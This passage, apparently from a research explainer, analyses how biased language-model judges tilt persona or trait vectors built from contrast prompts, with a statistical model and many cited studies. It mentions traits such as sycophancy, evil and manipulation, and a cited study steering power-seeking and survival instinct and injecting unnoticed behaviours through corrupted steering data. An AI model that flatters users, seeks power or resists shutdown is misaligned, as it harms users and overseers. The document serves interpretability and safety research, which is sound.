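# How the biases of language-model judges enter behavioural directions extracted from trait descriptions

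## From a trait description to a direction, and where the judge decides

A behavioural direction, also called a trait vector or persona vector, is a vector inside a language model that researchers use to represent a trait, such as politeness, malice or sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). They can use it to estimate how strongly a model is showing the trait, push the model towards or away from it, and screen training data for examples that would instil it. Building the vector requires a set of responses that show the trait and a set that do not. Reading thousands of responses by hand for every trait is slow, so a second language model, the judge, usually scores them, and its scores determine which responses go into each set. Length, confident tone, hedging and resemblance to the judge's own prose can also affect the scores, so the vector may encode some of the judge's stylistic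 biases along with the trait.

Most of this work follows the procedure in *Persona Vectors* (Runjin Chen and colleagues, 2025), which covered traits including evil, sycophancy and hallucination (stating made-up facts). Other groups have since rebuilt the procedure, in some cases for hundreds of traits, and some of their changes alter how much the judge decides.

### Building a direction for wisdom

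Suppose a researcher wants a direction for wisdom in Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta. This is the target model, whose internal state the researcher will record. It splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes each token through 32 layers of computation. After each layer, the token has a list of 4,096 numbers, called its activation at that layer. Each layer adds its result to the list it received, and researchers call this running total the residual stream. The 4,096 numbers can be treated as the coordinates of a point in space. The researcher hopes that wise responses lie, on average, to one side of unwise ones, so that a single arrow through this space points from less wise to wiser.

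In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) concede that the field has no precise definition of a persona, so they use a description in ordinary language and a rubric for scoring responses. The rubric is therefore part of the trait's definition from the start.

The researcher writes very little of this material. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) includes the template given to Claude Sonnet 4, a model from Anthropic. The template takes a trait word and a short description and asks for five pairs of instructions, forty questions and a scoring prompt. The paired instructions are the contrast prompts, one commanding the trait and the other its opposite. In the template's example, "impolite", one instruction tells the model to be harsh and not to soften its language, and the other tells it to stay respectful even when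 it gives its true opinion. For wisdom, one instruction might ask for answers with perspective and good judgement, and the other for rash answers that ignore consequences.

The questions have to give the trait a chance to appear without asking for it. For empathy, a clear example in *Neural Transparency* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2025) is a question about how to support a close friend who has just lost a job. One contrast prompt tells the model to listen and respond with compassion, and the other tells it to stay detached and treat the friend's emotions as irrelevant. Lu and colleagues used the same 240 questions throughout. One asks how the model views people who take credit for others' work, which an acerbic speaker and a diplomatic one should answer differently.

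The target model then generates rollouts, each of which is one response sampled under one instruction and one question. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) give the fullest account of this stage in *Anatomy of Post-Training*. They combine both prompts in each of five pairs with 240 questions, which yields 2,400 rollouts per trait, each at most 512 tokens long. Karny and colleagues sampled fewer, 400 per trait, and Sun and Zhang (2026), in *Persona Vectors in Games*, got 500 by combining ten instructions with 50 moral dilemmas.

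Some target models refuse to act out a trait, especially an unpleasant one. Geng, Abend and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs*, found that a bare trait word suppressed answers for negative traits, so they also named a fictional character known for the trait, such as Petyr Baelish from *Game of Thrones* for cunning. Moskvoretskii and colleagues studied models early in training that had not yet learned to follow instructions, so they replaced the instruction with a description of a character called Alex and turned each question into a situation that Alex faces.

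A judge then scores each response. In the template from Lu and colleagues, the scoring prompt contains the question, the response and a definition of the trait, but not the instruction that produced the response, so the judge has to score the text alone. The judge returns a number from 0 (trait absent) to 100 (trait strongly present), or the word REFUSAL. Geng and colleagues instead take the probability that the judge assigns to every whole number from 0 to 100 and compute the expected value, so a judge that splits its probability equally between 60 and 80 yields a score of 70. This makes the scale smoother, but the score still includes the effect of whatever leads the judge to prefer one text over another.

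A judge filter now discards responses that failed to do what their instruction asked. It removes low scorers from the "wise" pile and high scorers from the "rash" pile. Without this filter, the wise pile would include refusals, platitudes and answers in which the model ignored the instruction. Moskvoretskii and colleagues call filtering a requirement for recovering a meaningful direction, and they found it crucial for their earliest checkpoints, where the model could barely write. Their judge also scores coherence, and a response has to pass on both counts. Coherence is largely a quality of the writing, so their selection explicitly includes a judgement about prose.

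The remaining steps are arithmetic. The researcher runs each surviving response through the target model again, records the activations at some layer, and averages them over the tokens of the response. That gives one list of 4,096 numbers per response, and every response counts once in what follows, however long it is. The direction is the difference of means:

$$v^{(\ell)} = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{i \in P} h_i^{(\ell)} \;-\; \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{j \in N} h_j^{(\ell)}$$

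Here $P$ is the set of surviving responses from the trait prompts, $N$ the set from the opposite prompts, and $h_i^{(\ell)}$ the averaged activation of response $i$ at layer $\ell$. The subtraction cancels anything the two sets have in common on average, such as being in English or answering the same questions, and keeps every average difference between them, including unwanted ones. Wisdom affects the result only through the choice of responses in $P$ and $N$.

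The instruction can also affect the direction independently of the judge. Bhalla and colleagues average activations over response tokens only, but they record those activations with the instruction still in the model's context. Each response token's activations can therefore reflect the instruction to be wise as well as any wisdom in the response.

The formula gives a separate vector for every layer, and the researcher has to pick one. Bhalla and colleagues use layer 24 of 32. Sun and Zhang chose layer 20 of 28 in Qwen 2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, because the effects there were stable and easy to interpret. Geng and colleagues also use layer 20 in the instruction-tuned version of that model. Lu and colleagues default to the middle layer, and Moskvoretskii and colleagues use layer 16 or 20, depending on the model and the persona.

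The finished vector has two main uses, projection and steering. Projection measures an activation along the direction. Sun and Zhang compute this as the inner product $s = \langle a, v \rangle$, where $a$ is the activation averaged over a response, by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. Researchers read a higher number as more of the trait. Karny and colleagues project the activation at the last token of a user's custom instructions, before the chatbot has produced a word, and show the user the result as a forecast of the chatbot's personality. Steering changes the model's behaviour by adding $\beta v$ to its activations while it writes. A positive $\beta$ pushes the model towards the trait, and a negative one away from it. Steered towards altruism with $\beta = 3$, Sun and Zhang's model gave away up to 55 of its 100 dollars in a sharing game, compared with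 15 without steering. Too large a $\beta$ ruins the text, and at the extremes this model sometimes switched between English and Chinese.

### How strict the filter is

The groups agree on the general shape of the filter and disagree on where to cut.

| Work | Target model | Judge | What survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and Zhang | Qwen 2.5-7B | GPT-4.1-mini | Pairs in which the trait response scores 50 or more and its partner scores below 50 |
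| Bhalla and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B, further trained | Qwen3 235B | Single responses: 50 or more on the trait side, 50 or less on the opposite side |
| Karny and colleagues | Llama-3.2-3B | GPT-4.1-mini | Single responses: above 50 on the trait side, below 50 on the opposite side |
| Geng and colleagues | Qwen 2.5-7B | GPT-4.1-mini | Single responses: above 70 or below 30 |
| Moskvoretskii and colleagues | OLMo-3-7B | GPT-4.1-mini | Responses that pass on both trait and coherence |
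| Lu and colleagues | Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B, Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4.1-mini | Traits with at least ten prompt pairs whose scores differ by 50 or more |

A cutoff of 50 is lenient. If the "wise" instruction yields an answer that scores 55 and the "rash" instruction yields one that scores 45, both are kept, although their scores differ by only 10 points. Bhalla and colleagues' rubric calls for a score of 50 or more whenever the trait is at least somewhat present, so their filter on the trait side mostly removes responses that clearly fail to show the trait. A response that scores exactly 50 passes their filter on either side.

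Geng and colleagues discarded responses with scores in the middle of the scale, such as 60, regardless of their quality. They also dropped any trait with fewer than ten responses at either end of the scale. After this and a check on the questions, 385 of the 414 traits remained.

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu and colleagues describe the gap between paired scores as a test for whether to keep a trait at all. Since each trait has only five pairs of instructions, the count of ten presumably refers to instructions combined with questions. Applied to a single pair, a gap of 50 points is always at least as demanding as Bhalla and colleagues' cut at 50, because if two scores between 0 and 100 differ by at least 50, one must be at least 50 and the other at most 50. The gap test can be stricter or looser than the 30/70 rule. Scores of 72 and 28 pass the 30/70 rule but fail the gap test, while scores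 of 60 and 5 pass the gap test but the 30/70 rule rejects the 60. Bhalla and colleagues describe their pipeline as a replication of Lu and colleagues' with only the judge swapped, yet they report filtering with the cut at 50, whereas the original appendix describes the gap test. This difference matters when comparing vectors from the two papers.

It also matters whether the filter works on pairs or on single responses. When Sun and Zhang drop one response, they also drop its partner, so every dilemma appears equally often on both sides of the subtraction. A filter on single responses doesn't guarantee this balance. If the judge seldom rates answers about cooking as wise, the wise pile loses most of its cooking answers while the rash pile keeps them, and the subtraction leaves a cooking component in the vector.

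Filtering can also leave too few responses to average. If fewer than five pass the filter on either side, Bhalla and colleagues use the unfiltered set. Of their 240 traits, this happened only for "evil", the trait that most needed filtering. One side of its average therefore consists almost entirely of responses that the judge had rejected. Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, had the same problem with gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, which refused to produce evil examples. They reported the positive set as empty and took a vector from a less restricted variant of the model. That seems more honest than using the rejected responses, because readers can see that the original model gave no usable examples.

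Geng and colleagues compared the judge whose scores determine these cuts with human annotators. Four people read each of 100 responses and chose which of two opposite poles it expressed, or "hard to tell". The annotators agreed with one another on 76% of responses, and the judge agreed with them on 73%. This is decent evidence that the judge can distinguish joyful responses from miserable ones about as well as a person can. It is weaker evidence that the judge can reliably rank two sensible answers by wisdom, because the poles are closer and a person might well share the judge's bias toward polished prose.

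### Every point where a model's judgement enters

The filter is the most visible place where a language model's opinion shapes the vector. The full list is longer:

1. Choosing and describing the traits. Lu and colleagues drew up their 240 traits, with short descriptions, by going back and forth with Claude Sonnet 4.
2. Writing the contrast prompts, the questions and the rubric. The template asks for all of them in a single reply, tells the model to restate the trait in its own words for the rubric, and asks it to keep the rubric consistent with the prompts.
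3. Vetting the questions. Geng and colleagues had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash write ten scenarios per trait, and GPT-4.1-mini rejected any that named a pole, failed to separate the two poles or invited one kind of answer from everybody.
4. Scoring the responses for the filter, sometimes for coherence as well as for the trait.
5. Choosing the layer and the steering strength. Zeng and colleagues tried five layers and six strengths for each trait, and defined the best layer as the one where steering raised the judge's score the most. That turned out most often to be layer 20 in Qwen3-8B and layer 15 in gpt-oss-20b.
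6. Scoring the steered output, which is how most papers show that the vector works.

Consistency between prompts and rubric, the second item, is mostly good, but it can hide a bias that both share. Suppose the writing model has a narrow idea of wisdom, such as measured advice in balanced paragraphs. That idea goes into both the target model's instructions and the judge's rubric, so the responses score highly and pass the filter. The filter can catch a target model that disobeys its instructions, but not instructions that miss the trait.

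The same few models also serve as judges across studies. Five of the six groups in the table list GPT-4.1-mini as the judge, and Zeng and colleagues report that Chen and colleagues used it in the original work too. If GPT-4.1-mini is biased, a large share of the published vectors come from responses selected with that bias, and agreement among those vectors would be weak evidence that the bias is absent.

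Karny and colleagues used Claude Haiku 3.5 to write their prompts and chose a judge from a different company to keep Haiku from judging its own work. Llama wrote the responses, so this precaution separates the judge from the model that wrote the prompts. For convenience, Zeng and colleagues used gpt-oss-20b, one of their two target models, to judge both, and they acknowledge that correlated bias is possible when it scores its own text. Sun and Zhang used one judge to filter the responses, score the steered output and extract the model's final decision from its text, and they list "potential circularity and shared biases" among their limitations.

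### When the judge prunes and when it sorts

The standard recipe sorts responses mainly by the contrast prompts that produced them. Of the researcher's 2,400 rollouts, 1,200 come from instructions to be wise and 1,200 from instructions to be rash. The judge can discard a response but cannot move it to the other group, which for many traits is a real safeguard against the judge's biases. If every response passes, the vector is exactly what it would have been without a judge, and the fewer responses the judge discards, the less its preferences can alter the vector.

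The prompts also affect wording, before any judge sees the text. An instruction to be wise may well produce slower, longer, more qualified prose than an instruction to be rash. This is fine for some traits, because they are defined by wording. In Zeng and colleagues' inventory, "assertive" means confident with minimal hedging and "loquacious" means long, elaborated responses, so a vector for loquacity should track length. Wisdom is not defined by length, since a short answer can be wise and most people would say that a long one can be foolish.

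The safeguard disappears when the judge's labels alone define the groups. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu and colleagues built vectors for 275 roles, such as robot, bard and consultant, as well as for traits. For each role, they sampled 1,200 responses from one set of instructions and questions, with no opposing instruction. The judge then labelled each response as fully playing the role, somewhat playing it, or not playing it. If enough responses fell into both of the first two classes, they built two vectors for the role, such as "fully robot" and "somewhat robot". The instructions behind both were the same, so only the judge's label determines which vector a response contributes to. The risk looks modest here because the rubric depends on whether the model still identifies itself as an AI, which a reader can check in the response. There would be no comparable check for separating "fully wise"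 responses from "somewhat wise" ones.

Bhalla and colleagues provide a second example, in which a judge helped choose training data. They wanted to make a model more poetic only when it was doing creative writing, so they had Qwen3 235B go through 259,922 existing pairs of responses and mark those in which the preferred response was creative writing. It marked 7,997, about 3%. They were evidently worried that style would mislead the judge, because their prompt tells it to ignore decorative framing and consider the substance that remains. In one of the prompt's worked examples, an alien biologist explains how to reduce bias, which doesn't count as creative writing because the alien is only framing. But when they read through one catch-all category by hand, they found too many false positives, including speeches and role-play with nothing literary about them. They dropped that category, which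 left about 6,400 pairs. The prompt was careful and the property fairly concrete, yet the judge still sometimes mistook framing for substance, and it took reading samples to discover this.

The same problem arises when researchers train a probe on judge-labelled text. A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that learns to predict a label from a model's activations. Suppose a researcher skips the contrast prompts, collects ten thousand ordinary answers from chat logs, has a judge mark each as wise or unwise, and trains a probe on the result. The probe learns to predict the judge's verdict, so it can use anything in the activations that helps, whether that relates to wisdom or to sentence length. A difference of means between the answers marked wise and those marked unwise has the same weakness, because the judge sorted the answers rather than an instruction in the prompt.

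The standard recipe is less exposed to the judge's biases, but they can still affect the direction. Suppose two answers from the "wise" pile give equally good advice to someone thinking of leaving a stable job. The judge gives 78 to one that runs to four calm paragraphs and 64 to one that is two blunt sentences. A 30/70 filter includes the first in the average and discards the second. If the judge's scores follow style as well as wisdom across the rest of the 1,200 responses, the direction may encode both.

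## How a biased score turns the direction

The judge scored two answers 78 and 64, although their advice about leaving a stable job was equally good. A small statistical model can convert a preference like that into the angle by which the direction for wisdom turns towards length. The angles below are derived from the model's assumptions, not measured in a real extraction, although several experiments have tested parts of the argument with confounds other than length.

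### One trait and one style

Each response has a wisdom $T$ and a length $S$, both measured in standard deviations from the average. Any other stylistic confound could take the place of length. The correlation between $T$ and $S$ across the responses is $\rho$. If $\rho$ is zero, long answers are no wiser than short ones on average.

The target model's activation $h$ and the judge's score $J$ both depend on these two numbers:

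$$h = \mu + aT + bS + \text{noise}, \qquad J = T + \lambda S + \text{error}$$

Here $\mu$ is the average activation, $a$ is the vector that one standard deviation of wisdom adds to it, and $b$ is the vector that one standard deviation of length adds. The researcher wants $a$. The noise stands for everything else about the response, such as its topic, which in this model has no effect on the score. $J$ is centred on zero instead of 50, and its error is random.

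The judge's style weight, $\lambda$, is how much the score changes with length when wisdom stays the same. Suppose one standard deviation of wisdom adds 20 points to the score. With $\lambda = 0.5$, one standard deviation of length adds 10 points, so the 14-point gap between the two answers would mean that they differ in length by 1.4 standard deviations.

Now let the judge do all the sorting, as it does when a researcher has it label ordinary chat answers. Responses with $J$ above some threshold $\tau$ go into the "wise" set, those with $J$ below $-\tau$ go into the "unwise" set, and the researcher discards the rest. Assume too that all these quantities are jointly normal, which means roughly that each follows a bell curve and that the relationships between them are straight lines. The average wisdom of responses with a given score is then proportional to that score, and the slope is the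 covariance of $T$ and $J$ divided by the variance of $J$. The same rule holds for length. The two covariances are

$$\mathrm{Cov}(T, J) = 1 + \lambda\rho, \qquad \mathrm{Cov}(S, J) = \lambda + \rho$$

The unwise set is a mirror image of the wise set, so subtracting one average from the other doubles both effects, and the noise averages out. The difference of means is therefore

$$v \;\propto\; a(1 + \lambda\rho) + b(\lambda + \rho)$$

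Each term corresponds to a different route from the score to the vector:

- The 1 is the intended route. The judge gives wiser responses higher scores, so they end up in the wise set.
- The $\lambda\rho$ is a lucky accident. The judge favours long responses, and if long responses tend to be wiser, this brings in some extra wisdom.
- The $\lambda$ next to $b$ is the judge's bias. Long responses get into the wise set because they are long.
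- The $\rho$ next to $b$ has nothing to do with bias. The judge picks wise responses, and these happen to be longer.

To calculate angles, we assume that $a$ and $b$ are perpendicular and equally long. The style-to-trait ratio in the table is the coefficient of $b$ divided by the coefficient of $a$. The cosine is that of the angle between the extracted vector and $a$, so it is 1 when they point the same way.

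| Judge's style weight λ | Correlation ρ | Style-to-trait ratio | Cosine with the trait | Angle from the trait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0° |
| 0 | 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.96 | 17° |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.89 | 27° |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.70 | 0.82 | 35° |

The cosine in the third row is 0.89, but the ratio is a better guide to what happens when someone uses the vector. Projecting a new response onto $v$ gives $T + 0.5S$, up to a constant scale and offset and ignoring noise. This is the judge's own score without its random error, so it includes the judge's length bias. A response that is one standard deviation longer gets the same increase as one that is half a standard deviation wiser. Steering has the same problem, because adding one unit of wisdom to the target model's activations also adds half a unit of length.

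### Bias in the judge and correlation in the data

In the second row of the table, the judge is unbiased but the vector is still tilted. If wise answers in the pool tend to be longer, even a perfect judge selects longer answers, and the subtraction cannot separate wisdom from length.

Zhou and Gerych (2026), in *ConceptBasis*, measured this effect in a model that represents images and captions as vectors. They computed a direction for each of 256 visual concepts by comparing images that show the concept with images that don't. Such a direction also picks up whatever tends to appear alongside the concept, such as sky for "airplane". They then estimated all the directions jointly, using a regression that, for each concept, holds the other 255 fixed. This reduced the typical overlap between two directions (the root mean square of their cosines) from 0.171 to 0.111, so roughly a third of the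 overlap came from concepts appearing together in the photographs. The same arithmetic of group averages applies to chat responses, though the setting is very different.

In the most extreme case, the trait and the confound almost coincide. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) describes a classification task in which, on one type of item, a model answered "contradiction" in nearly all its successes and "entailment" in its failures. A vector from failure to success should then capture a preference for "contradiction", whether or not it also captures something about reasoning. In the formula, when $\rho$ reaches 1, the style-to-trait ratio is also 1 for any positive $\lambda$, so improving the judge does not change the ratio.

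The two sources can also cancel. With $\lambda = 0.5$ and $\rho = -0.5$, the coefficient of $b$ in the vector is zero. This could happen if the shorter responses in a pool tended to be wiser and the judge's bias toward length exactly offset this. A vector with no detectable style therefore doesn't prove that the judge is unbiased, and the same judge could contaminate the vector for another trait, where the correlation is different.

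The two problems need different repairs. A better judge reduces $\lambda$ but does not change $\rho$. Reducing $\rho$ requires balancing the responses for length before the judge scores them, which does not affect $\lambda$.

I think a correlation in the data can properly help a direction detect a trait, as long as the new data have the same correlation as the old. If wise answers really are longer, for example, length is evidence of wisdom. Zhou and Gerych's results partly support this. They tested how well each direction ranked unseen images by whether the concept was present. The ordinary group averages did best, with a score of 0.907 (where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance), against 0.868 for their cleaner directions. For steering, though, the correlation is contamination, because making an answer longer doesn't make it wiser.

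### Random error shortens the vector and bias rotates it

The judge's random error is missing from the formula for the direction. It appears only in the vector's length, which the proportional sign hides. In full,

$$v = \frac{2m}{\sigma_J}\left[a(1 + \lambda\rho) + b(\lambda + \rho)\right]$$

where $\sigma_J$ is the standard deviation of the scores and $m$ is the average score in the wise set, in units of $\sigma_J$. Random error makes the scores more spread out, so $\sigma_J$ grows and the vector shrinks. Suppose $\lambda = 0.5$, $\rho = 0$, and the researcher splits the responses at the middle score. Adding random error as variable as wisdom itself shortens the vector by about 25% and leaves its angle at 27 degrees.

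A stricter threshold makes the vector longer without changing its angle. If the researcher keeps only responses more than one standard deviation from the middle score, the vector is 1.9 times as long as with the even split. The two groups of responses differ more in wisdom, but the gap in response length grows by the same factor. Requiring scores above 90 from a biased judge therefore amplifies the judge's biases along with the trait.

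Anderson, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Dataset Corruption in LLM Steering*, compared random and systematic errors by deliberately damaging training data. They used six behaviours, including power-seeking and survival instinct, with 800 training pairs each, and three open models of 3 to 7 billion parameters. Replacing some of the pairs with strings of random characters shortened the vector but hardly changed its angle. Swapping the labels on some pairs shortened it much more, again with little change in angle. This is expected, because swapping a fraction $p$ of the pairs multiplies the vector by $1 - 2p$, which is 0.6 when $p$ is 20%. But when they replaced pairs with examples of a different behaviour, the vector turned towards that behaviour.

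A judge that favours length resembles the last case. In the model, replacing a third of the wisdom pairs with pairs that differ only in length would give the same style-to-trait ratio as $\lambda = 0.5$. Anderson and colleagues found that steering mostly still worked when up to 10–20% of the data was corrupted, which corresponds to ratios between 0.11 and 0.25. A style weight of 0.5 is above that range, though the comparison is loose because their behaviours differ in more than style. They also warn that an injected behaviour may go unnoticed because steering towards the original one still works.

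The rate of agreement with human raters doesn't show whether a judge's errors are random or biased. In Geng and colleagues' human check, annotators thought that 79% of the responses that passed the filter showed the intended pole, 15% were ambiguous and 6% showed the opposite pole. If those mistakes were random, they would shorten the vector by roughly a quarter and have little other effect, but if they were mostly polished answers that the judge had overrated, they would also change the vector's direction.

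A second judge helps correct bias only if its biases differ from the first judge's. Zeng and colleagues had gpt-oss-20b and GPT-4.1-mini score the same steered responses from a third model on three traits, and the two judges' scores rose and fell similarly. This is good evidence against large random errors, but little evidence against a bias both judges share, such as giving the same undue weight to style. Averaging their scores would reduce the random error but leave the shared bias in place.

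Random error also makes the extracted direction more sensitive to sampling noise. An extraction averages a limited number of responses, so some noise remains, and it alters the direction of a shorter vector more. This may explain why Geng and colleagues' trait vectors matched human personality ratings better for traits on which the judge separated the two poles more widely (a correlation of 0.31 across 385 traits). They attribute the pattern to noise in the judge's scores. Their comparison ignores vector length, so shrinkage alone could not produce the pattern, but shrinkage combined with sampling noise could. Averaging more responses would fix this problem, but if the scores are biased, it would only estimate the biased direction more precisely.

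### When contrast prompts do the sorting

When contrast prompts sort the responses, the judge's bias affects the direction only through the responses the judge rejects, and we can calculate the size of the effect with the same model. For the pile from the "wise" instruction, we measure $T$ and $S$ in standard deviations within that pile. With $\lambda = 0.5$, $\rho = 0$ and no random error, the responses that pass the filter are longer on average than the whole pile, by an amount that depends on the keep rate. If the "rash" pile has the same keep rate, its surviving responses are shorter by the same amount. The last two columns assume that the instructions alone make the piles differ by two standard deviations in wisdom and not at all in length.

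| Responses kept | Style shift in each pile | Style-to-trait ratio | Cosine with the trait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 95% | 0.05 | 0.04 | 1.00 |
| 50% | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.98 |
| 20% | 0.63 | 0.28 | 0.96 |

These distortions are much smaller than the 27 degrees the same judge causes when it does all the sorting, because the instructions supply a large difference in wisdom that doesn't depend on the judge. Here a stricter threshold does change the angle, because it replaces some of the instructions' influence with the judge's. As the keep rate falls towards zero, the ratio rises towards 0.5, the value for a judge working alone.

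The keep rate for each side is therefore the number to look for in a paper. Geng and colleagues sampled 150 responses for each pole of each trait. When the instruction contained only the trait word, 18 of 54 harmful poles produced fewer than ten usable responses, a keep rate below 7%. At ten out of 150, the model gives a style shift of 0.87 standard deviations. Naming a fictional character instead reduced the number of harmful poles with fewer than ten usable responses to 5, and giving both the character and the trait reduced it to zero. In the model, these fuller instructions also limit the judge's influence, because the filter rejects fewer responses.

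They also tested whether stricter selection changed their results. Starting from responses that had passed the 30/70 filter, they tightened the cutoffs to 20/80 and 10/90, and separately kept only the ten most extreme responses per pole. The pattern of similarities among 112 trait vectors barely changed, correlating with the original at 0.998, 0.978 and 0.958. This is a useful check on random error but weak evidence about bias, because a judge with a constant style weight could produce the same stability. They acknowledge that they could not test the effect of the first filter, because they had not saved activations for the responses it rejected.

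The same arithmetic applies to style differences that the instructions themselves produce. Suppose the wise instruction produces answers one standard deviation longer than the rash instruction, and the piles are still two standard deviations apart in wisdom. The style-to-trait ratio is then 0.5 even if every response passes. That is as bad as letting the biased judge do all the sorting, and replacing the judge would not help.

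Filtering with a biased judge can even reduce the direction's bias if the instructions are more biased than the judge. The filter moves the ratio of length to wisdom from the value set by the instructions towards the judge's own. If the instructions changed length as much as wisdom, the ratio would start at 1, and a filter that kept half the responses would lower it to 0.79.

Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, found that the wording of prompts affects the direction. He compared seven types of prompt for extracting the same behaviours from Llama 2-7B-Chat, using 36 datasets of two-choice questions. The vectors pointed in noticeably different directions but steered about equally well. Some of the difference could come from style, although his comparison doesn't isolate it. Since several different vectors can steer successfully, a researcher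 can't tell from steering alone which one is closest to the trait.

### Where the model breaks

Real judges are unlikely to treat style as a fixed bonus. A judge might use length to settle borderline cases and ignore it when an answer is obviously wise. A stricter threshold would then give a cleaner vector. Or it might reserve scores above 90 for answers that are both wise and elaborate, and then a stricter threshold would make the vector worse. The claim that the threshold doesn't affect the angle assumes that $\lambda$ is constant across the scale.

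Scores and styles also don't follow bell curves. A few responses are usually much longer than the rest, and a judge may give most of its scores at a few round numbers. The wise and unwise sets are then no longer symmetric. A few very long answers could account for most of the length difference between them, and moving the cutoff by a few points could add or remove many responses at once.

The cosine depends on the assumption that the vectors have equal lengths. If one standard deviation of length moves the activations twice as far as one standard deviation of wisdom, the ratio for $\lambda = 0.5$ and $\rho = 0$ doubles to 1 and the cosine falls from 0.89 to 0.71. A modest bias towards a feature that the target model represents strongly can therefore turn the direction further than a large bias towards one it barely represents. Later sections cover the sizes of particular biases, but predicting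 their effect also requires knowing how strongly the target model represents each feature.

The directions $a$ and $b$ are also unlikely to be exactly at right angles. In Zhou and Gerych's image model, the overlap that remained after the joint regression was 0.111, while random directions in a space of that size would overlap by about 0.06. If $a$ and $b$ have a cosine of 0.3, the vector for $\lambda = 0.5$ and $\rho = 0$ has a cosine of 0.92 with the trait, which looks better than the 0.89 for right angles, but its cosine with style also rises, from 0.45 to 0.64. Even a perfectly clean trait vector would have a cosine of 0.3 with style, so some overlap with a length direction doesn't show that the judge was biased.

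Finally, activations may not be a simple sum of trait and style. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) extracted vectors from multiple-choice questions and randomised whether the trait-showing answer was labelled A or B, or Yes or No where that applied. No judge selected the examples, and the labels were balanced, so under a simple sum the vector should have no label component. Yet steering often worked better when the desired answer had one particular label, and for some datasets this explained much of the variation in how well steering worked between questions. This may be because the effect of moving along $a$ depends on the confound, which a model with separate terms for $T$ and $S$ leaves out. Balancing the data is still worthwhile, but it doesn't guarantee that a vector will work equally well on every style of response.

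### A confound planted on purpose

*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) reports the closest measured analogue to the model, with topic as the confound. Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues took ten concepts, such as dog training and islands, from the steering benchmark AxBench and grouped the instructions into five topics by the activations they produced. They then built two datasets of equal size, one with the natural mix of topics and one with about 90% of its examples from a single topic.

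Their figures are for a variant of the difference of means. They subtracted the average of all the concepts' means from the target concept's mean, rather than subtracting the mean of an opposite set. With the skewed data, the resulting vector had a cosine of 0.849 with the topic direction. They scored steered responses from 0 to 2 on a combined measure of concept expression, instruction following and fluency. The score fell from 0.565 with the balanced data to 0.306 with the skewed data, a drop of 46%.

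They then used their knowledge of the planted topic to subtract its component from the skewed vector, and the score rose to 0.583. Removing this one direction recovered the whole loss, so the topic component caused nearly all of it, rather than other possible flaws in the skewed dataset, such as covering fewer situations. The small gain over the balanced score may mean that the natural mix was slightly uneven too, or it may be chance, since there were only ten concepts.

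In the model's terms, this is a case of $\rho$, not $\lambda$, because the sampling created the imbalance and no judge was involved. It is also a severe case, since a cosine of 0.849 means that the topic component was about 1.6 times as large as the rest of the vector, compared with 0.5 for the biased judge in the third row of the first table. Anderson and colleagues found that steering still works after moderate changes of angle, so a milder tilt would probably cause a loss of less than 46%.

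Length mixed into a vector might also be harder to notice than an unwanted topic. A topic that intrudes on an unrelated question makes the answer visibly worse, and the score drops. A wisdom vector that also encodes length would make answers longer as well as wiser, and a judge that favours length would give higher scores for both changes.

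## Why labels such as "wise" and "manipulative" leave room for style

The style weight λ depends on the label being scored as well as on the judge. For example, an answer's length could affect a judge's score for whether the answer is wise, but not the same judge's score for whether it is in French. How far style can move the score depends partly on how much the label leaves to interpretation, and trait words such as "wise" and "manipulative" leave a lot.

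"Wise" and "manipulative" are evaluative labels, which praise or blame a response as well as describing it. A label is evaluative if two readers could agree on everything they can point to in a response, such as its wording, length, facts and advice, and still disagree about whether the label applies. Such readers couldn't disagree about "in French", and they could disagree about "loquacious" only over how long a response must be to qualify. But they could agree that a response mentions a deadline twice and describes what happens to people who miss it, and still disagree about whether this is a fair warning or undue pressure, and so whether the response is "manipulative".

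The judge has to return a score even when the trait label is vague. A rubric that lists perspective and good judgement as criteria for wisdom doesn't help much, because "good judgement" is about as hard to score as "wisdom". *Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues, 2024) argues that a judge cannot choose between two responses without some preferences of its own. The paper calls a bias explicit if it comes from the judge's instructions and implicit if it comes from the judge itself. The less specific the rubric is, the more the score depends on implicit bias, including general impressions of how a good answer sounds.

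The effect should also change sign with the label. A judge biased toward polished prose would rate polished answers too high for wisdom and too low for manipulation. The wisdom vector would then contain some polish and the manipulation vector some of its opposite, so the two vectors would look more opposed than the traits are. This is a conjecture about trait vectors, but researchers have measured several of the steps that lead to it.

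### Agreement on concrete and evaluative traits

*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) compared how people and language-model judges rate five traits of chatbots. The traits came from 25 models' answers to a questionnaire about their own behaviour, which each model completed 30 times. The same models then responded to 20 everyday prompts, five times per prompt, giving 2,500 responses. Three judges (Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) rated these responses, but none rated a model from its own developer. A group of 151 people rated 300 of the responses using the same statements as the judges.

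The table gives agreement on individual responses as intraclass correlations, which are 1 when raters agree perfectly and near 0 when their scores are almost unrelated. The human column uses averaged ratings and the judge column uses single ratings, so the figures are best compared within a column.

| Trait | What a high score means | Among people | Among judges | People with judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
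| Guardedness | Cautious, refuses ambiguous requests | 0.43 | 0.82 | 0.51 |
| Verbosity | Adds disclaimers, preambles and offers | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.45 |
| Responsiveness | Adapts, structures and engages | 0.18 | 0.49 | 0.42 |
| Boldness | Original, confident and opinionated | 0.25 | 0.43 | 0.16 |
| Deference | Stays in scope and withholds judgement | 0.20 | 0.31 | 0.12 |

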